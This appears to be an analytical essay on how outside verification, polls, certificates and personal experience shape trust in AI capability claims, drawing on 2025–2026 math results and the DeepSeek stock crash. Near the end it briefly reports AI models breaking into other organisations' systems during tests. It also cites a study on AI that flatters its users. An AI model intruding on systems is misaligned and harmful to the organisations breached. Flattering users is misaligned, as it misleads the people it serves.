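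After OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in August 2026, two experts lost some trust in how the company credited and publicised its work, though their complaints were not about mistakes in the proofs. In Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Steven Miller of Yeshiva University argues that the company effectively plagiarised an argument he had published in 2016 about packing balls in 1,000 or more dimensions. Another result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he found that its key step combined ideas from two recent papers. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to give proper credit, and blamed "the big PR machine that wants to sound as impressive as possible".

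### How to tell whether a check made the difference

An experiment would give the cleanest evidence. Researchers could show the same announcement to two randomly chosen groups of experts and tell only one group that outsiders had confirmed it. Any difference in belief, beyond chance, would come from being told about the confirmation. Nobody seems to have run this experiment with mathematicians.

Failing that, researchers could ask the same experts what they believe before an announcement, after it but before anyone has checked it, and after the check. If their views changed mostly before the check, the announcement alone had persuaded them. Even then, the prospect of a check might have helped persuade them, since a company has less reason to bluff if outsiders can soon expose it.

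Without such evidence, it is hard to separate the effect of better checks from the effect of better AI. The timeline in djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) runs from the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025 to the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Companies released more computer-checked proofs over that period, but the results also became far more impressive, so a mathematician who came to take AI seriously could have been responding to either. Howlett's *The summer AI ate math* reports that Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture appeared right after ChatGPT had solved two other major problems, and days before Terence Tao lectured at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. Tao told the audience, "It is a very confusing mess right now."

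### Two OpenAI announcements, seven months apart

In October 2025 Thomas Bloom accused OpenAI of misrepresenting what GPT-5 had done with ten Erdős problems. In May 2026 he called the company's disproof of the unit distance conjecture "both surprising and impressive". Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". OpenAI had asked outsiders to check the proof, but that may not explain the change.

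But outsiders checked both announcements. The first failed and the second passed, so mathematicians were reacting to what the checks found as well as to OpenAI having arranged one. The results also differed, since GPT-5 had found old papers, whereas the later model proved something new. The unit distance problem was also much more important. Bloom had put it on a list of his top ten Erdős problems that April, partly because earlier AI solutions had led people to think that all of Erdős's problems were trivial. Nobody had selected the critics in October, but for the second announcement OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access and published their reactions, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

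With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say how much the checking contributed to the warmer reception. A better comparison would be an equally important result that a company announced with no preparation. The Jacobian counterexample comes close, because it reached mathematicians as a "tweet-length equation", without any panel of referees, and unsettled the congress within days.

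### What the nine mathematicians gave as reasons

The reflections in Alon and colleagues' paper on the disproof show what each of the nine found persuasive. Gowers's is the most useful because it describes what he believed before he saw any proof. When Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him about the result on a Zoom call, Gowers mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view" and wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had disproved it, which was "a big relief". He could imagine a model finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

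Gowers greatly revised his view on Bubeck's word alone, seven months after Bubeck's own post had helped start the Erdős affair. He then took back part of that revision because the result was different from what he had thought, not because anyone had found an error. He still bet that AI would soon produce solutions to many problems that would be harder to explain away.

Bloom had expected AI to make progress on a couple of his ten problems eventually, but not within a month. He was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample, and even less surprised when he saw that it was a natural generalisation of Erdős's own construction. He also asks whether an AI proof teaches mathematicians something new about the problem, and for this one he answered "a moderated yes".

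Daniel Litt, who had checked the proof for OpenAI, called it the first autonomous AI result that he found "exciting in itself, as opposed to as a leading indicator". Noga Alon emphasized that many excellent researchers had tried the problem and failed, and said his own brief use of ChatGPT had already impressed him. Jacob Tsimerman had once tried to build a counterexample and got nowhere. Arul Shankar concluded from the model's chain of thought that AI models can have original ideas. The model had tried a wide range of constructions, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Victor Wang said that checking went smoothly because the final argument was only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Will Sawin wrote almost entirely about the mathematics.

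Melanie Matchett Wood accepted the proof but warned against drawing hasty conclusions from it. She believed the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the model's. She also pointed out that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

For these nine experts, the check settled whether the conjecture was false. They based their arguments about what AI might do next mostly on how hard the problem was and how the model had solved it.

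### Tests that changed a mind, and tests that didn't

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, had argued for years that language models do well on benchmarks largely by memorising. Their very low scores on his puzzles were part of his evidence. When o3 did well on the semi-private tasks in December 2024, he wrote that people would have to update their intuitions about AI, because the model could adapt to tasks it had not seen before. But he also said that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles and was not artificial general intelligence.

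Chollet's change of mind is the one most clearly linked to a verification practice. His main objection was memorisation, which unpublished questions are designed to rule out, and his own foundation had run the test. Better AI also contributed, since earlier models had failed the same kind of test.

First Proof's first batch of problems also led some mathematicians to revise their expectations. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that OpenAI and Google between them solved as many as eight of the ten problems, at least partially. "The performance was higher than I expected," Litt says in the article. Litt also said that the models had produced thousands of pages of "garbage".

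Tamara Kolda, who wrote the tenth problem, drew a narrower conclusion from the same test. Two commercial models solved her problem using a published technique that her own solution did not use, and neither cited the source. In *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, Kolda writes that AI will change mathematical research forever, but that she has no illusions about its "genuine reasoning capability". One of her reasons is that an AI system is a set of equations with weights learned from data. Test results can't refute this reason, because it would be equally true of a system that solved all ten problems. She also suspects that a model's chance of success depends on how common the approach is in the literature, which could be tested with problems that need an unfamiliar approach.

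OpenAI said its staff had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful. The mathematician Michael Harris, who published Kolda's essay in his newsletter, considered this a breach of the rules. He also thought some readers would already be suspicious of anything OpenAI claimed about mathematics.

### Accepting the results without trusting the company

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed responses from mathematicians within days of OpenAI's release of hundreds of papers on 6 October 2026. Xiaolei Wu woke up to a list that included almost all the major open problems in group theory, and asked where the file had come from. Wu described moving past disbelief after learning that OpenAI had officially released it. Wu "had expected this day to arrive", but about a year later. Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favourite technique of his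 in the solutions to two very different problems. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in a New York Times report, carried by The Straits Times as *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), that one of the proofs would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal".

Few of these people could have checked much in so short a time. They presumably relied on OpenAI's recent record, the Lean proofs that came with some of the papers, and whether the ideas looked right to them.

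Their acceptance did not extend to OpenAI. Henry Wilton expected the checking to take months, and complained that the company had not shared how it selected the problems or how often it failed. OpenAI had given a figure of about 4,000 attempts, but Wilton either had not seen it or did not find it sufficient. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and thought mathematics would have to change, whatever people thought of the AI companies' behaviour. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had no doubt that mathematicians could use the new ideas, but still wanted them to hold the companies' "feet to the fire". A month earlier, rumours about the origins of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had spread among mathematicians before the company announced it. OpenAI denied the rumours, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

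### Forecasts before and after

Forecasts can show changes of mind that people don't report or don't notice. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same people repeatedly, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise. In summer 2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AI's impact on society by 2040. They used a scale that runs up to 10, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average answers of people who took part both times. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions.

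| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% (about 40 people) raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point. If those 69 people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The shift in the averages may still be real, but it is small for nine months that included the Erdős affair, First Proof's first batch and several new generations of models.

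The second round closed nine days before OpenAI announced the unit distance result, so it can't show how that result affected anyone. An earlier question from the same panel would make a better test. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 4% a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof ten months after the forecast appeared. Asking the panel about the remaining prize problems just before and just after outsiders confirmed such a proof would nearly isolate the effect of that confirmation.

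Forecasters have sometimes done well with unconfirmed figures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The starting score on FrontierMath was 2%, or 24% if OpenAI's announced score for o3 is counted. The median forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%. A forecaster who ignored o3's unconfirmed score would probably have guessed too low.

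Individual experts have also been slow to catch up with confirmed results. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Tao estimated in autumn 2026 that humans and AI would settle the Riemann hypothesis in about 2050. Levent Alpöge announced a proof about a month after Tao's estimate.

### The early-career survey

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). Romero (2026) reports in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* that about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen. Romero also reports that 76% expected a harder path to a permanent job and 77% felt less motivated to do research. Almost everyone answered before OpenAI's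 October release.

The survey is good evidence of alarm but only indirect evidence of what the respondents believe AI can do. Someone who doubts AI's abilities might still leave because hiring committees don't share those doubts, or because research is less enjoyable when a machine may solve the problem first. Litt, by contrast, expected AI to improve rapidly and expected to do the best work of his life with it. The question also doesn't distinguish a small drop in the chance of staying from a large one. The people who chose to answer may have been more worried than those who didn't.

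Respondents' spending may be a better guide to their beliefs. DeepTech reports that about 17% of them pay $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT. This suggests that they find it useful, though many seem to be paying because they fear falling behind.

### Which practices experts mention

The experts who explained their views mostly cited proofs they or their colleagues could check. Chollet cited a test on unpublished questions, and Litt and Kolda cited a blind competition. Shankar learned from what OpenAI released about the model's reasoning, while Wood and Wilton cited the lack of information about failures as a reason for caution.

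Many experts also cite their own experience with AI, which no company or evaluator arranged. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), Matt Baker says he has used AI to prove and formalise new theorems. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch base their expectations partly on long-standing problems that AI has solved and partly on what a model can now produce within an hour. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though some of that rise may come from authors becoming more open about using it. Mathematicians who use a model every week have less need to rely on tests run by others.

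None of these mathematicians mentions pre-registration, cryptographic commitments or secure enclaves. This is only weak evidence against those practices, because experts have had few chances to respond to them. For example, the first enclave test of a commercial model produced no published score. Experts in other fields may rely more on outside evaluators. Some forecasters revised their predictions after METR's assessment of Anthropic.

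## What has changed public trust

Most people can't read a mathematical proof or judge an evaluator's methods, so they have to rely on the company, news reports and their own experience of AI.

"Trust in AI" can mean trust in a product, trust in a company to behave responsibly, or belief in a company's statement about what its model can do. These can move in different directions. For example, someone who becomes convinced that a model can break into banks may trust its maker less for having built it. Pollsters mostly ask about trust in products and companies.

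### What people tell pollsters

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted between 17 and 23 February 2026. In it, 59% of respondents had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Over the same period, the share who used chatbots rose from 33% to 49%, although a change in the question may account for some of the rise. But distrust fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. Changes in the quality of AI model testing are unlikely to explain these opposite shifts.

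Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but above 2023 and 2024 levels. The question covers any business that uses AI, so a respondent might be thinking of a bank or a supermarket rather than OpenAI.

The largest international survey reached over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). It asked how much confidence people had in different kinds of organisation "to develop and use AI in the best interests of the public". University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) reports that 64% of people in advanced economies had confidence in big technology companies. More than half of that 64% had only "moderate" confidence,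 so the contrast with the much lower American results is weaker than it looks. In emerging economies, 84% had confidence in these companies.

People have clearer preferences about who should test AI. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of US adults said that independent experts should run safety tests before release, while 48% chose the government and 37% the companies (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Respondents could evidently choose more than one, so many of those who want outside tests may also be happy for companies to run their own.

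These preferences are less firm when the question concerns a real case. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. But when choosing between the US government and Anthropic to determine whether a particular model was safe, 30% of the same respondents trusted the government more and 14% trusted Anthropic more, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

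All these questions about testing concern safety. No major poll seems to have asked who should confirm that a model can prove theorems or write software.

The Melbourne survey asked people whether they would be "more willing to trust an AI system" under eight conditions. Assurance by an independent third party ranked last, with 74% agreeing, and the right to opt out of having one's data used ranked first, with 86%. The wording encourages agreement, since hardly anyone would say that a safeguard made them less willing to trust a system. The ranking may therefore be more informative than the percentages, and it suggests that people value control over their own data more than an auditor's approval.

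### Belief in what AI can do

The Bentley University–Gallup survey behind *Americans Cool Toward AI* comes closest to measuring belief in capabilities. Respondents rate whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Between 2023 and 2026, the share answering "worse" fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. The share answering "better" hardly changed, so most of the people who changed their answer seem to have moved to "about as well".

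Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. So the public has modestly raised its estimate of AI's abilities. But Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in one year.

None of these polls included a question about why people had changed their minds, so the results don't show whether verification contributed to the change.

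### Experiments with certificates

Researchers have tested whether certificates and labels on AI products affect trust, with conflicting results. Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment in which members of the public saw the same capability announcement with and without an independent check.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest for them. One group got an automated adviser with no assurance. A second group got the same adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a German testing body. A third group read that the automated adviser came with a formal proof that it worked correctly, and a fourth got a human adviser.

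On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the adviser without assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the proof runs from about −0.34 to +0.10 points, so a large benefit is unlikely. People handed over about €4,300 more to the adviser with the proof than to the one without assurance, but the sums varied so much that this difference could easily be chance.

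The wording may have weakened the certificate's effect. Participants read that certification showed the adviser met certain standards, and then that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". That caveat accurately describes many certificates, but few companies would include it in a press release.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three other experiments, and in each a simple certification label did raise trust in an AI system and people's intention to use it. Labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than labels that didn't. Seeing a labelled system also made people trust unlabelled systems less. If the same happened with capability announcements, one company's audit would make people trust its rivals' unaudited claims less, giving the rivals a reason to seek audits too. The first experiment was small, with 128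 people recruited through social media and direct messages.

The identity of the certifier may explain some of the disagreement. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preregistered study, found that seals generally made no difference but raised trust among people who trusted the institution issuing them. Researchers can't randomly assign people to trust an institution, so those participants may have differed in other ways. Still, this is the most direct evidence available that the certifier's identity matters. It also fits the polls, in which people distinguish sharply between independent experts, governments and companies. Participants in the study wanted formal verification most, although they understood seals for it least.

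A certificate can also reduce trust. *Why So Skeptical?*, an experiment with 757 people on the seals that websites display, found that people who doubt such seals trust a company less when it displays one.

### How far the experiments carry over

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a capability claim, because some of its participants saw accuracy scores. In each of ten rounds, people either made a decision themselves or delegated it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. Those who saw the scores chose better systems but didn't delegate more often. Even people with full information about the systems delegated only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. They earned about 20% less than they could have by always delegating.

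By analogy, a benchmark score in a launch announcement might help a customer choose between two chatbots without persuading a sceptic to use either. But the experiment used accurate scores provided by the researchers, so it doesn't show whether people would discount a company's own figures or believe them more if an outsider confirmed them.

Stated trust also does not reliably predict behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered study with 2,610 participants, tested labels warning that an AI system tended to flatter its users. The labels lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people.

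Evidence from other industries is more encouraging. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), in which Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed their four levels of audit, cites several studies showing that audits make organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone. However, Brundage and his colleagues favour auditing, and financial auditors work with settled rules that AI evaluators mostly lack.

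People also have less reason to check who verified a capability announcement than who certified a product. Someone choosing an investment adviser has a decision to make, but someone who reads that an unreleased model has solved a problem in topology does not, and may not notice who confirmed the claim. Naming an evaluator could therefore have only a small effect. An experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations. Tausch and colleagues had about 130. A good experiment would also vary the evaluator's name and funding, and include a version in which the evaluator failed to confirm the claim.

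### Personal experience

After the investment decision, Tausch and colleagues told half of the participants that their adviser had made 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect. Participants also read that market conditions were partly responsible, which made the outcome weak evidence about the adviser's quality, but it still affected their trust far more than a formal proof had.

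The participants may have been acting rationally. The proof was meant to show that the adviser respected a client's appetite for risk, but that doesn't guarantee a profit, which a client may care about more. The money and the five years were also imaginary, so the experiment only approximates real experience.

In another experiment, 644 people used an AI system that identified bacterial infestations. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a secondhand summary of the study, reports that a certificate raised average trust from 3.19 to 3.53 before participants used the system. After they used it, the certificate no longer directly affected trust, and the system's reliability mattered most.

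Many more people can now judge AI from their own experience. In February 2026, 36% of US adults said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 22% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center (2026). In the 2025 Gallup poll, 46% of AI users trusted AI somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. Using AI may build trust, but people who already trust it are also more likely to use it. Even if experience builds trust in the products, it doesn't seem to have raised trust in the companies much, since confidence in them stayed flat in Pew's surveys while chatbot use grew by half.

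Experience is also a poor test if people don't check the answers, because they will count confident wrong answers as successes. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that only 15% of Americans always compare AI answers with another source, and another 18% do so most of the time. And nobody can learn from a free chatbot whether a company's internal model has disproved a conjecture, because how well the chatbot writes a recipe or a letter isn't evidence for or against the proof.

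### DeepSeek and the stock market

Investors have money at stake, so their trades may show what they believe better than a poll does. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by about 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any US company. Commentators blamed DeepSeek's model R1, but investors had known some of the relevant facts for weeks.

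| Date | What became public | Nvidia's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | Weights of DeepSeek's base model V3, with a stated cost of about $5.6 million for its final training run | Little changed |
| 20 January 2025 | R1's weights and paper | Slightly up over the week |
| By 27 January | DeepSeek's app passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart of free apps | Down 17% in a day |
| 28 January | No comparable news | Up 9% |

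The timing suggests that the release of the weights did not cause the crash by itself. Anyone had been able to download R1 for a week before the crash, and outsiders had begun to confirm its scores. Just before the crash, the public started using the app in large numbers and the story spread well beyond specialists.

But the pattern of losses suggests that investors concluded good AI would need far less computation than they had thought. Shares in Vistra, an American electricity company that investors expected to profit from new data centres, fell by 28%. Shares in Apple, which had spent much less than its rivals on building AI, rose by about 3%. If investors had concluded only that a Chinese company could match OpenAI, they would have had little reason to sell shares in an electricity company.

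The most likely explanation combines the two. The app's popularity drew investors' attention, the open weights made R1's ability hard to dismiss, and investors used the reported training cost to decide which shares to sell. They were therefore acting partly on the claim that was hardest for outsiders to check. The $5.6 million figure left out earlier research and experiments, and outsiders couldn't confirm it from the weights. The lower figure of $294,000 for R1 itself can't have influenced investors, because DeepSeek hadn't yet published it.

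Investors had better evidence about the cost of running the model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model o1, and outsiders could run R1's weights to check whether DeepSeek's price was plausible. Nvidia's stock rebounded on 28 January but recovered less than half of its loss. We can't separate these causes using one crash, and some investors probably sold only because they expected others to.

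### How the news conveys a check

Most people hear about capability announcements from headlines, which rarely have room to explain who checked the result. In its headline on the unit distance result, Ars Technica wrote that an OpenAI model had "solved a famous math problem". The Associated Press wrote that an Anthropic worker "claims to have solved" the Riemann hypothesis. A reader might think the first result was more secure, although several programs had accepted the proof of the second. The word "claims" can describe both an unexamined social media post and a proof that a computer has checked line by line.

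Some reporters distinguish confirmed claims from unconfirmed ones in the body of the article. Scientific American's report on the unit distance proof separated the mathematics, which outsiders had confirmed, from OpenAI's account of how the model produced it, which they had not confirmed. Nobody appears to have measured how often news reports make this distinction or whether readers remember it.

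In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) complain that most reporters concentrated on what the models could do and paid less attention to the fact that the companies decide which failures the public hears about.

They want Congress to pass the FRONTIER Act, which would license independent organisations to verify companies' safety frameworks. They point out that aircraft makers and drug companies don't have the final say on their own tests. The argument is strong for failures, which a company has strong reason to hide. But they overstate it in saying that the public knows of the break-ins "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". They write that the security team at Hugging Face, one of the victims, also noticed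 the intrusion, so that team could have made it public.

The argument against companies verifying their own results is weaker when anyone can recheck them. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, observes that people can download the proofs that OpenAI released in August and verify them in minutes, while engineering and biotechnology have nothing comparable.

For those other fields, Taylor, who helped to set up the US government's AI testing centre, wants the centre to publish a set of its evaluations. Taylor objects to a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body paid for by the leading AI companies, because it would leave those companies to measure themselves. A government tester may not reassure the public much either, since 67% of Americans told Pew they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. But if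 the centre published its methods, the independent experts people say they prefer could repeat the tests.
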